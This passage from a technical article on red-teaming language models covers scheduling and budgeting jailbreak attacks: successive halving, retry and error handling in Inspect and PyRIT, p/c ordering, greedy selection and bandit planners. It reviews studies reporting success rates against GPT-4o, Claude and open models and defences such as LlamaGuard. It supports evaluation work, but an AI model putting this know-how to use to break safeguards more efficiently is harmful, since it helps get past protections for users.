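An attack may also not meet the theory's assumptions. If no run can break the goal, ℓ is infinite and the sequence never ends, so the tester still needs an overall cap. Restarting wastes calls when every run goes the same way. In the ten-goal example, the sequence first allows four calls in a row on its seventh run, so each breakable goal breaks on its twelfth call instead of its fourth. Running all ten goals that far would take 120 calls. Success is unmistakable in a Las Vegas algorithm, but a judge makes mistakes, and every extra response is another chance of a false alarm.

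### Dropping weak candidates early

A tester with several ways to attack one goal can start them all and drop the ones that do badly. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) describes a method of this kind, now often called *successive halving*. The method divides the budget equally among rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each. With 16 candidates and 128 calls, there are four rounds of 32 calls.

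| Round | Candidates | Calls for each | Running total for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 30 |

An equal split would give every candidate eight calls. Halving gives the two finalists 30 each, which is better if the early rounds usually keep the best candidates.

Halving can do worse than the equal division when early scores don't predict later success. Suppose that only one of the 16 candidates can succeed, that it can resume between rounds, and that the judge records only success or failure. Until that candidate succeeds, all 16 score zero, so the tester drops half of them at random.

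| Calls the working candidate needs | Chance of success with halving | Chance of success with eight calls each |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3–6 | 50% | 100% |
| 7–8 | 25% | 100% |
| 9–14 | 25% | 0% |
| 15–30 | 12.5% | 0% |

A judge that gives partial marks can improve these odds if the marks predict success. But an attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates slowly, for example, would score badly in the first round, and the tester would drop it more often than if they dropped attacks at random.

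The averages from He and colleagues show how this could happen with real attacks. Dropping the worse half of the four attacks that trailed ReNeLLM in the earlier table after five calls would have kept TAP and PAIR and removed Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming. By 100 calls, the two removed attacks had overtaken both of the others. Halving would still have kept ReNeLLM, so it does less harm to a tester who needs only the best attack than to one who wants several good ones. Scores for candidates on a single goal would be much noisier than these averages over many goals.

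A longer first round reduces the risk. The same 128 calls could give all 16 candidates four calls each and then give the best four another 16 each. This guarantees success if the working candidate needs four calls or fewer, but each finalist gets only 20 calls in total instead of 30.

### Timeouts, retries and crashes

If a call never returns, the attempt never reaches its call cap, and only a time limit can end it. An ordinary time limit also counts time spent waiting on a busy provider, so an attempt may run out of time when it has barely begun. Inspect therefore has a separate limit on working time, which excludes most waiting. UK AISI advises setting both time limits, since an attempt can run much longer than its working limit.

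Rate limits can cause long delays under Inspect's default settings. When a provider rejects a call for a temporary reason, Inspect retries it indefinitely. It waits three seconds before the first retry, about 25 minutes before the tenth, and 30 minutes before each later one. If the wait doubles each time up to the tenth retry, ten rejections in a row delay an attempt by 51 minutes. The tester can limit the number of retries or the time spent on them.

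PyRIT stops retrying sooner. According to Microsoft's *Resiliency and Retry*, it tries a rate-limited call up to ten times by default and waits 5 to 220 seconds between tries, so the total wait is at most 33 minutes. It doesn't retry after an unknown error, such as a failed login, because the call would probably fail again.

PyRIT's retries can multiply, however. If a judge's answer has the wrong format, PyRIT asks again, up to ten times, and each of those requests may need ten tries to get past a rate limit. With three retries of the whole test, a tester who counts verdicts could record one verdict for 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 requests in the worst case.

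The harm from a crash depends on how much of the test has to run again. PyRIT doesn't restart a failed test by default, but when the tester restarts it, PyRIT skips the goals it has already completed. If the connection fails on goal 61 of 100, only 40 goals remain. By default, Inspect aborts the whole run at the first error in any sample, which helps during debugging but is a poor setting for a long test. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes how to tolerate a set number or share of errors instead. Inspect keeps the completed samples in either case.

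An attempt can hold up the rest even after a restart. UK AISI describes samples that hang until someone kills the program, then hang again when Inspect recovers the other results and reruns the unfinished samples. An optional setting closes the hung samples as errors so that the run can finish. The tester can also limit how many samples may be closed this way, such as 10%, because a provider outage would leave most samples unfinished and closing them all would discard most of the test.

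### Running attempts side by side

Parallel workers keep a test moving while one call hangs, but some attempts then start before earlier results are in. They don't replace caps. Suppose four workers take turns using the 100 calls in the ten-goal example, with no cap. If three of them start on the three unbreakable goals, they use 75 calls, leaving the fourth with 25, enough to break six of the other seven goals. With only three workers, all of them could get stuck on the unbreakable goals, and the test would break none.

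Tools vary widely in how many calls or operations they run at once by default. Inspect starts with 20 simultaneous calls to a model and can rise to 100. It cuts the number by a fifth when the provider signals a rate limit, but not when the provider's server fails, since sending fewer calls wouldn't fix the server. Microsoft gives four simultaneous operations as the default for a PyRIT test. garak runs attempts in parallel only if the tester turns that setting on, and NVIDIA recommends leaving it off for probes that use a language model to develop their attacks.

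Parallel attempts can still block one another if they run in the same program. Inspect switches to another attempt whenever one is waiting, but UK AISI's *Parallelism* warns that a single ordinary blocking web request stops every other attempt until it returns. Inspect also saves completed results less often when it runs more attempts at once, so a crash can lose more of them.

Isolating attempts from each other protects the results as well as the speed. If two attempts share a conversation, the target's answer to one depends on what the other has asked. If they share files, one can read or overwrite the other's. Inspect can give each sample its own container, a closed-off environment with separate files. Microsoft describes a separate setup and clean-up for each PyRIT attack, and the clean-up runs even after an error. Neither measure separates attempts that use the same account. If the provider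 suspends that account, every attempt using it stops. If the target keeps memory between conversations, the attempts are no longer independent.

### Errors are not refusals

Suppose that 100 attempts produce 20 successes, 50 refusals and 30 timeouts. If the tester counts the timeouts as refusals, the attack success rate is 20%. If the tester leaves them out, the rate is 20 out of 70, or 29%. If all 30 timed-out attempts would have succeeded, the rate would be 50%. A reader can't choose between these figures unless the log separates timeouts from refusals.

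A tester can't make this separation from Inspect's scores alone, because a sample that reaches a limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". A sample that ends in an error gets no score by default. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* adds a third outcome, "unscored", for cases such as a judge's answer that the program can't read. The success rate excludes errors and unscored results. Scores can also include a reason, with standard labels for a refusal, an empty answer and a failed judge. When a tester repeats each sample and averages the results, Inspect may discard reasons that differ between repeats, so the individual records are worth keeping.

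By default, Inspect doesn't treat a refusal by the provider's content filter as an error, but testers can change this. The change makes sense when refusals get in the way of measuring something else. It would badly distort a red-team test, where a refusal means the defence worked. If all 50 refusals in the example came from the filter and counted as errors, they would drop out along with the timeouts, and the success rate would become 20 out of 20.

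Retries can also inflate the rate. UK AISI warns that inputs that cause more errors get more retries and therefore more chances of success. If sample retries are on, an error in the judging can lead Inspect to run the whole sample again, including the target's answer. PyRIT repeats a call when the response is empty. If a filter blocks answers by returning nothing, each repeat is another chance to get past the filter, and the tester should count it as another target call.

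The attacker model can refuse too. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, the documentation of another open testing tool, the tool counts an attack as an error if the attacker model declined its role before anything succeeded, because the result doesn't show how well the target's defences work. The tool excludes these attacks from the success rate and reports their number separately for each attack type. DefectDojo, a tool that imports PyRIT's results, lists PyRIT's four outcomes as success, failure, undetermined and error.

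An attempt that reaches its call cap counts differently from one that a fault interrupts. If the cap is ten calls and all ten fail, the attempt counts as a failure in ASR@10. If the connection drops after three failed calls, one of the other seven might have succeeded, so the attempt counts only towards budgets of up to three calls. Both attempts are *censored*, meaning that the tester knows only that success would have taken more calls than the attempt made. Statistical methods for censored data can use both if the log records how many calls each attempt made and why it stopped.

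## Choosing the order before the test starts

Caps and retry limits control how long an attempt can run, but the tester still has to decide which attack to run first. If they estimate how often each attack succeeds and how much of the budget it uses, they can work out a good order before sending anything to the target.

### Independent attacks

Suppose that attack i succeeds with a known probability pᵢ and uses an average of cᵢ units of the budget, and that attacks succeed independently of one another. The tester runs the attacks one at a time until one succeeds or all have failed. Running them from highest to lowest pᵢ/cᵢ, the chance of success per unit of budget, uses the least budget on average.

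To prove this, take any order and swap two neighbours, i and j. Let R be the chance that every attack before them fails. If i goes first, the pair adds R[cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ] to the expected cost, because j runs only if i fails. If j goes first, the pair adds R[cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ]. Subtracting the second from the first gives

R(pⱼcᵢ − pᵢcⱼ).

This is negative when pᵢ/cᵢ is greater than pⱼ/cⱼ, so running i first is cheaper in that case. The swap doesn't affect the expected cost of any other attack, because earlier attacks have already run and later ones run only if both i and j fail, which has the same probability in either order. So whenever an attack comes directly before one with a higher ratio, swapping them lowers the expected cost. Repeating these swaps puts the whole list in descending order of p/c.

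For example, attack A succeeds 60% of the time and uses 30 units of the budget, B succeeds 30% of the time and uses 5, and C succeeds 10% of the time and uses 1. Their ratios of success rate to budget used are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1.

| Order | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 30 | 24.40 |
| B, C, A | 5 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 30 | 24.60 |
| B, A, C | 5 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 1 | 26.28 |
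| C, A, B | 1 + 0.9 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 | 29.80 |
| A, C, B | 30 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 5 | 32.20 |
| A, B, C | 30 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 1 | 32.28 |

Every order has the same 74.8% chance of breaking the goal. Starting with the strongest attack uses about a third more units than the best order, because the tester often spends 30 units on a goal that an attack using fewer units would have broken.

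When attacks run up to a cap on target calls, c is the average number of calls per goal and p is the success rate at that cap, so c/p is the number of calls per broken goal. In the earlier example, c/p was 6.5 for attack X and 5.8 for attack Y, so Y would go first if their results were independent.

The rule is much older than jailbreaking. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews its use in areas such as medical diagnosis and database searches. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013) tested it on motorcycle repair, assuming that exactly one part was faulty. The rule is also optimal under that assumption, although the faults are mutually exclusive rather than independent. For one symptom, the expected time to find the fault was 50 minutes with a mechanic's order and 32 with the p/c order. The mechanic had put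 an air leak third, although it was the most likely cause and among the quickest to check. Across five symptoms and two mechanics, the rule cut the expected time by an average of 14%.

### A hard limit changes the choice

The p/c rule assumes the budget covers every attack on the list. If only one attempt is allowed, A is the best choice because it has the highest success rate, and C, which the rule puts first, is the worst.

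Now suppose the tester can spend 35 units on the goal. If they follow the p/c order, they spend 6 units on C and B and have 29 left, one too few for A. Their chance of success is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. If they skip C, they can run both A and B, and their chance rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%. B should go first, since that order uses 26 units on average and the reverse uses 32.

Under a hard limit, the tester therefore first chooses the set of attacks that fits the budget and has the best chance of at least one success, then puts that set in p/c order. When the attacks have different costs, choosing the set is a *knapsack problem*, which means choosing items to maximize their total value within a weight limit. An attack's weight is its cost, and its value is −ln(1 − p), because adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances of failure. The values are 0.92 for A, 0.36 for B and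 0.11 for C. A computer can solve this exactly for a library of 30 attacks when costs are small whole numbers.

The per-goal limit matters less if the goals share a budget. With 100 goals and a strict limit of 35 units each, running B and then A breaks 72 goals on average and uses about 2,600 units. If the tester pools the 3,500 units, the units left over from goals that break early can go to goals that need more than 35. The tester can then run C, B and A on every goal, which breaks about 75 goals and uses about 2,440 units.

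### Attacks that break the same goals

Real attacks are rarely independent, and the two with the highest success rates can make a poor pair, as in the earlier example with 100 goals. Now let A, B and C be three attacks of equal cost, tested on ten goals. A breaks goals 1 to 6, B breaks 1 to 5, and C breaks 7 to 9, so A and B together break six goals, while A and C break nine. Assuming independence would predict 80% for A and B and 72% for A and C, which ranks the pairs in the wrong order.

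After A has failed, the useful figure is the share of the remaining goals that the next attack breaks. B breaks none of them, and C breaks three out of four.

Attacks can also overlap without exploiting the same weakness, because some goals are easier than others. Suppose every attack succeeds 90% of the time on half the goals and 10% of the time on the other half, so each attack succeeds 50% of the time overall. Two attacks would break 99% of the easy goals and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall, compared with 75% if their results were independent across the whole list. Once one attack has failed, the goal is probably hard, and the next attack's chance of success falls from 50% to 18%.

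According to Ünlüyurt, sorting attacks by p/c gives the best order if they are independent. If they are dependent, finding the best order is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case.

A fixed order is enough for a single goal if the judge reports only success or failure. The tester reaches the fourth attack only if the first three have failed, so they can choose the fourth before the test starts. Changing the order during the test helps only if the feedback contains more information, such as partial scores.

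### Choosing the next attack greedily

*Greedy selection* accounts for overlap by counting only newly broken goals. The tester starts with the attack that broke the most goals in earlier results, removes those goals, picks the attack that broke the most of the remaining goals, and so on. In the ten-goal example, this gives A and then C.

Greedy selection does not always give the best order. For example, suppose there are eight goals and three attacks of equal cost, where P breaks goals 1 to 4, Q breaks 5 to 8, and R breaks 3 to 7. Greedy selection takes R first because it breaks five goals, then P, which adds two, for a total of seven. P and Q together would break all eight. R is therefore the best choice with one attempt per goal, but P and Q are best with two, so no single order is best for both Success@1 and Success@2.

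There is a limit to how badly greedy selection can do. Let M be the largest number of goals that any K attacks can break, and suppose that the greedy choices have broken G so far. The best K attacks together break at least M − G of the remaining goals, so at least one of them must break (M − G)/K or more. The next greedy choice does at least as well, which shrinks the shortfall M − G by at least a fraction 1/K. After K choices the shortfall is at most

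M(1 − 1/K)ᴷ,

which is always less than M/e, or about 37% of M. Greedy selection therefore breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the most that K attacks could break. With K = 5 the guarantee is slightly better, at 67%. The same argument shows that ten greedy choices break at least 89% as many goals as the best five attacks.

No fast method can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e for every K unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit matters little when choosing five attacks from a library of 30, because a computer can check all 142,506 combinations. Greedy selection is more useful for larger libraries, or when the tester wants one list that works reasonably well wherever the budget runs out.

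A tester may instead want to minimise the average number of attempts before each goal breaks, a problem computer scientists call *min-sum set cover*. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) recounts that Feige and colleagues proved in 2004 that the greedy order takes at most four times the smallest possible total, and that no fast method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. A factor of four is a weak guarantee, but the greedy order can do much better. With the eight goals, the order R, P, Q breaks five on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the third, a total of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 attempts. Running P and then Q also takes 12.

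When attacks have different costs, the greedy rule picks the one that adds the most broken goals per unit of cost. Streeter and Golovin, in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, proved that both guarantees still hold, including when successes are random and some goals are harder than others. They treat each combination of an attack and the time it gets as a separate option, so an attack capped at one call and the same attack capped at ten calls are two options. The greedy rule can then start with a short run of one attack, switch to another, and return to the first later.

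The 63% guarantee applies only when the budget runs out exactly at the end of a greedy step. In the 35-unit example, the greedy rule runs C and B, has too little budget left for A, and ends with a 37% chance of success, only about half of the 72% available. A simple precaution is to compare the greedy list with the best single attack that fits the budget, which here is A, at 60%.

### Where the success rates come from

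All of this depends on estimates of p made before the test, called priors. The most direct source is an earlier test of the same attacks on other goals. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* took its priors from 50 goals that were not in the final test.

Fifty goals give only a rough ranking. Suppose that two attacks have true success rates of 40% and 50%, and that their results are independent. After 50 goals each, the weaker attack will have the higher score about 13% of the time. With fewer trials, the top scores can be mostly luck. If 30 attacks all have a true success rate of 30% and the tester tries each on ten goals, the best score will average about 61%, so the tester will greatly overestimate whichever attack came first. An attack with a true rate of 20% also has an 11% chance of failing on all ten goals. Taking its rate as zero would put it last, so testers often add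 one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns 0 out of 10 into 1 out of 12. Testers can also overestimate a set of attacks chosen because together they covered many goals, since some of that coverage is luck and won't recur on new goals.

Mistakes in p often matter less for the total cost than for the order. In the first example, if C's true success rate were 5% instead of 10%, B should go first. But keeping C first would cost an average of 25.70 units instead of 25.65. Orponen and Greiner (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of Finding Good Search Strategies*, make the same point in general: small errors can change the best order drastically, but they change its cost only a little. They also worked out how many trials are always enough. With n unknown attacks and a total cost of C for running all of them,

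N = 2(nC/ε)² ln(2n/δ)

trials of each attack give an order whose expected cost is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within one unit in the three-attack example with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 112,000 trials of each attack. Since it has to cover the worst possible case, it is no use for planning a real test.

It makes more sense to judge a probability estimate by the cost of the search it leads to, as *Pandora's Regret* (2026) does. In the three-attack example, A stays last even if the tester believes it always succeeds, because its ratio would still be 1/30. But estimating B's success rate at 5% instead of 30% would put B last and raise the expected cost from 24.4 to 29.8 units. Extra trials would therefore be more useful on B than on A.

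Earlier tests can also give biased estimates if they stopped work on each goal at the first success. Suppose that such a test ran A first in the ten-goal example. It would then have tried every later attack only on goals 7 to 10. B would have a record of 0 out of 4, although it breaks 5 of the ten goals, and C would have 3 out of 4, although it breaks only 3 of the ten. These figures are right for choosing what to run after A, but not for choosing what to run first. Measuring overlap requires trying several attacks on the same goals, including goals that have already been broken. The judge and the cap on calls should also match those in the new test, since both can change which attack looks strongest.

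Priors from another model are riskier, because an attack that achieves every goal on one model can achieve none on another, as Fang and colleagues found. The mechanics in Kalagnanam and Henrion's study similarly disagreed even about which faults were more common, probably because those at dealerships saw newer motorcycles than those at independent garages.

Adding a defence to the same model can also make a prior out of date. If the defence cut every success rate by the same proportion, the order would stay the same, but defences affect some attacks far more than others. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* tested three on GPT-5.2:

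| Defence | How it works | Attacks it weakens most |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | Infers the underlying request from the model's answer | Those that disguise the request |
| SmoothLLM | Runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results | Those that depend on exact wording or formatting |
| LlamaGuard | Uses a separate model to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe | Those whose prompts or answers are easy to recognise as harmful |

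An attack that breaks the model 80% of the time but gets past LlamaGuard only 10% of the time succeeds 8% of the time overall. One that breaks the model 50% of the time and gets past LlamaGuard 60% of the time succeeds 30% of the time. In the study, adding LlamaGuard moved the first-ranked attack out of the top ten and the seventh-ranked attack to first.

A language model can suggest an order when past results are missing or out of date. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*, GPT-4o read the code for each attack and described how it works and when it is likely to succeed. For each goal, it then ranked all 30 attacks by how well they suited the goal and the target model, using past success rates as supporting evidence. This ranking did at least as well as ranking by past rates alone in the study's comparisons. However, GPT-4o guessed from the code when each attack would work, and these guesses were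 not measurements. The prompt also described the target model without mentioning its defences.

The ranking instructions don't account for how many calls each attack needs, so an attack that needs dozens can rank above one that needs a single call. The ranking also doesn't include success probabilities, so the tester can't correct it by dividing each attack's probability by its number of calls. The instructions do place different kinds of attack near the top, which is a rough substitute for greedy selection. But attacks that work in different ways may still succeed on the same easy goals, and the tester can only find this out from results of running them on the same goals.

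## Learning the order during the test

A test also produces evidence about which attacks work. If the attack with the best past record fails on the first ten goals, the tester can move it down the list before the eleventh. *Bandit algorithms* are rules for doing this, choosing among options while learning which one works best.

### Attacks as slot machines

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates, and any coin spent learning about a bad machine can't be spent on the best one. For a red-teamer, each attack is a machine and each attempt is a coin. The reward is 1 if the judge reports a success and 0 if not. The red-teamer sees the result of the attack they ran, but not what the other attacks would have done on the same goal.

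*Regret* is the number of successes the tester loses, on average, by not using the best attack from the start. If the best attack has a success rate of μ* and attempt t earns a reward of rₜ, the regret after T attempts is

R(T) = Tμ* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

Suppose three attacks succeed on 60%, 40% and 20% of goals, and the tester has 300 attempts, each on a new goal. Using only the best attack would give 180 successes on average. Rotating among the three gives 120, a regret of 60. Trying each attack on 20 goals and then using the most successful one for the other 240 gives 168, a regret of 12, provided the chosen attack is the best one. About one time in ten, the 40% attack does best in the trials by chance, and the regret is about 60 again.

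Bandit algorithms avoid this by committing gradually. The total regret of a good one grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so its average regret per attempt approaches zero as the test gets longer.

Regret measures how far the tester falls short of always using the single best attack, which suits a test with one attempt per goal. If each goal gets several attempts, regret doesn't account for overlap, so two attacks that break the same goals can rank first and second. A tester could instead reward only new kinds of failure, but the studies below counted every success equally.

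### Four update rules

Let nᵢ be the number of attempts made so far with attack i, n the total across all attacks, and mᵢ the share of attack i's attempts that succeeded.

*Epsilon-greedy* runs the attack with the highest mᵢ most of the time. With a small probability ε it picks an attack at random instead. After each attempt it updates the average:

mᵢ ← mᵢ + (r − mᵢ)/nᵢ.

The random attempts continue throughout the test, and they use hopeless attacks as often as promising ones. In the three-attack example with ε = 0.1, they reduce the number of successes by two per 100 attempts, however long the test lasts.

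*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) adds a bonus for attacks with few attempts. It tries every attack once and then runs the one with the highest value of

mᵢ + c√(ln n / nᵢ),

where a larger c means more exploration. Suppose that c = 1, attack A has succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts, and attack B in 2 of 8. A scores 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 and B scores 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95, so UCB runs B next, although B's record is only half as good.

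*Thompson sampling* represents each attack's unknown success rate with a Beta(α, β) probability distribution, which has a mean of α/(α + β) and gets narrower as α and β grow. Before each choice, the rule draws one random value from every attack's distribution and runs the attack with the highest value. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. An attack with few attempts has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes high enough for the rule to run it again.

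*EXP3* gives each of the N attacks a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1, and runs attack i with probability

pᵢ = (1 − γ) wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w_N) + γ/N.

The setting γ is the share of attempts that it spreads evenly over all attacks. After an attempt, only the weight of the attack that ran can change:

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(γr / (N pᵢ)).

With four attacks and γ = 0.2, a success multiplies an attack's weight by 1.22 if the attack had a 25% chance of running and by 2.72 if it had a 5% chance. The larger increase makes up for the unlikely attack running less often. The recorded probabilities can also be used after the test to estimate each attack's success rate. Dividing each of the attack's successes by its probability at the time, adding these up and dividing by the total number of attempts across all attacks gives an unbiased estimate, though a noisy one if the attack seldom ran.

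The first three rules assume that each attack has a fixed success rate and that results are independent draws from it. EXP3 makes neither assumption, so its guarantee holds for any sequence of results, even one an opponent chose to make it perform badly. But the guarantee is weak in a short test. Its upper limit on regret is proportional to √(TN ln N), where T is the number of attempts and N is the number of attacks. With 30 attacks and 500 attempts, this is 226, or 45% of all attempts, before multiplying by a constant. With 50,000 attempts, it falls to about 4.5%.

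### Starting from past results

Thompson sampling can start from a prior. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*, which compares this rule with three other schedulers, turns a past success rate p into

α = 5p + 1, β = 5(1 − p) + 1.

The past rate counts as five trials. The extra 1 in each formula is the imaginary success or failure added for smoothing, as described earlier. An attack with a past rate of 0.8 therefore starts at Beta(5, 2).

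| Failures so far | Attack with past rate 0.8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 |
| 1 | Beta(5, 3) | 0.63 |
| 2 | Beta(5, 4) | 0.56 |
| 3 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 |

An untried attack with a past rate of 0.5 starts at Beta(3.5, 3.5). At first, the value drawn for the attack with a past rate of 0.8 is higher 81% of the time. After that attack fails three times in a row, both have a mean of 0.50.

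The past rates in that study came from 50 goals, so counting them as only five trials gives a light prior that discards most of their weight. At full weight, the 0.8 attack would start at Beta(41, 11), and its mean would fall to 0.50 only after 30 straight failures. The light prior makes sense when a new defence may have blocked the attack. If nothing has changed, the light prior seldom does much harm, because an attack that succeeds 80% of the time fails three times in a row less than 1% of the time.

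Before each goal, the study draws one value per attack, sorts the attacks by these values, and keeps that order until an attack succeeds or the attempts for that goal run out. Results on one goal affect the order only for later goals.

### Four planners with 200 attempts each

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared planners for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some teams attack coding assistants that other teams defend. Each simulation rotated through seven conversational attacks for 200 conversations, and then a planner chose the attack for each of the next 200. Epsilon-greedy used ε = 0.3, UCB used c = 2, and Thompson sampling started every attack at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely.

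The table gives the attempts in the second stage against Llama-3.1-8B, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | Rotation | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility coding | 29 (55%) | 6 (83%) | 4 (75%) | 0 |
| Security events | 29 (79%) | 9 (89%) | 35 (86%) | 22 (68%) |
| Code completion | 28 (86%) | 147 (86%) | 57 (89%) | 121 (87%) |
| Code translation | 29 (93%) | 11 (82%) | 28 (82%) | 2 (100%) |
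| RedTreez | 28 (89%) | 10 (80%) | 13 (85%) | 0 |
| Red-DAT | 29 (83%) | 7 (57%) | 36 (83%) | 27 (81%) |
| MRT-Ferret | 28 (89%) | 10 (100%) | 27 (74%) | 28 (86%) |
| Total as published | 200 (78%) | 200 (85%) | 200 (84%) | 200 (84%) |

The published total for rotation is 156 successes, but the seven rows add up to 164, or 82%. If the rows are right, the planners gained only two or three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Six of the seven attacks succeeded about 80–90% of the time, so there was little to gain from choosing among them.

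Planning helped much more on a harder target. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, rotation succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 57% for epsilon-greedy, 65.5% for UCB and 70.5% for Thompson sampling. On Amazon Nova Pro, rotation already succeeded 80% of the time, and the three planners reached between 85% and 87.5%. The first 200 conversations also count towards the budget. If they succeeded 29% of the time on Claude, Thompson sampling's average there over all 400 was about 50%.

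Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition because they wanted variety, and it spread its attempts more evenly over the attacks. This even spread was a disadvantage when they added a second planner to pick one of ten categories of malicious code for each conversation. UCB split its attempts almost equally among the categories and scored 85%, compared with 84% for rotation and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy.

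The formula explains the even split. The planner kept separate records for each attack, so it had at most 200 conversations for estimating success rates across about 50 combinations of attack and category. For an attack with 40 conversations, four in each category, and c = 2, the bonus for each category is 1.92, which is larger than any possible difference in success rates. One more attempt in a category cuts its bonus to about 1.72, so a category that succeeds 20 percentage points more often than the others earns only about one extra attempt.

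### Ten styles and the cost of exploring

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten prompt-writing models, each in a different style, such as slang or role play. During the test, a bandit chooses the style for each attempt, using a safety classifier's verdict on the target's answer as the reward. The main comparison used 104 harmful instructions. With one attempt per instruction, the bandit has only about ten attempts per style, on average, to learn from.

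The table gives the share of instructions that succeeded within one attempt and within ten. Atoxia is an earlier attack that trains on a different model and doesn't adapt to the target.

| Target | Atoxia | Epsilon-greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.4% → 92.7% | 35.6% → 97.1% | 30.8% → 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.6% → 88.3% | 31.2% → 94.2% | 24.0% → 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% → 82.4% | 36.6% → 85.6% | 29.8% → 93.3% |

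With one attempt, both bandits lost to Atoxia on every model, but with ten, both won. Ziakas and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, therefore claim the advantage only for "sufficient exploration budgets". Exploring was also a greater disadvantage under a small budget in a test on HarmBench goals. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, UCB scored 51.0% to epsilon-greedy's 67.5% with ten queries per goal, and the gap narrowed to 74.5% against 80.5% with twenty.

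Ten attempts would beat one even without learning, so these figures don't isolate the bandit's contribution. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B isolates it, with one attempt per instruction. Choosing styles with a bandit instead of at random raised the success rate from 38.5% to 50.9% when an untrained model wrote the prompts, and from 55.8% to 58.7% when the trained models wrote them. The second gain amounts to three instructions out of 104. For all these rates, an answer counts as a success if a search finds no refusal phrases in it, even if the answer is useless.

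Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the style a bandit uses most shows where a model is weak, but it may just be the first style that worked. In their own results, the two bandits differed in their most-used style on three of four models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy spent 71% of its attempts on uncommon dialects, while UCB used historical scenarios most, in 35% of its attempts.

### Seventy attacks on fifteen models

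*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is the largest of these studies. It tested 70 attacks on 15 open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters. The algorithms learned by running one attack on each of 9,036 harmful requests, then chose attacks for 1,239 others. Trying every attack on every learning request would have taken about 632,500 calls to each model instead of 9,036.

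In one experiment, the algorithms learned on five subject areas and then chose one attack for each request in a sixth. These are the success rates, averaged over models and subjects:

| Algorithm | Takes the request's wording into account | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority, which sees all 70 results for each request | no | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | no | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | no | 73.0% |
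| LinUCB | yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | yes | 47.2% |

Thompson sampling came within two points of the method that uses every result, while making one-seventieth as many calls. EXP3 always runs some attacks at random, which probably explains part of its lower score. Learning on all six subjects changed the averages by at most about six points.

Much of the benefit came from finding attacks that suit a particular model. On gpt-oss-20b, Thompson sampling succeeded 49% of the time, while the attack with the highest average success rate across all the models succeeded 6% of the time. What an algorithm learned on one model sometimes worked on a closely related model. EXP3's choices from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 succeeded on 87% of requests to the 27-billion version, two percentage points less than when it learned on the larger model. Choices learned on Llama-3.1-8B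 succeeded only 21% of the time on Grok, a commercial model.

The study's headline success rate of 97% was measured with five different attacks on each test request instead of one, after the tester had learned on the first set. It is an average over the models and is comparable to Success@5, not to the single-attempt rates in the table. Five attempts help any scheduler, even a random one. The requests were also fairly easy, since the models complied with 44% of them on average without any attack.

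Shukla and colleagues also compared bandits with a small exhaustive trial that uses the same number of calls. The trial runs all 70 attacks on the first 129 learning requests and keeps the most successful one. For Llama-3.1-70B, they searched for an order of requests that would mislead the trial, and found one in which a weak attack did best on the first 129. That attack succeeded on 5.1% of the test requests, while Thompson sampling, learning from the requests in the same order, reached 67.2%.

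This result supports shuffling the goals more than it supports using a bandit. If the 129 requests were a random sample, each attack's measured rate would usually be within about nine points of its true rate, so an attack with a rate near 5% would have almost no chance of scoring higher than one near 67%. Shukla and colleagues say that bandit guarantees hold even for hostile orders, which is true of EXP3 but not of Thompson sampling, the method they used here. Trying every attack on every goal also shows which attacks break the same goals, which trying only one attack per goal can't show.

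### Too few attempts, and goals of unequal difficulty

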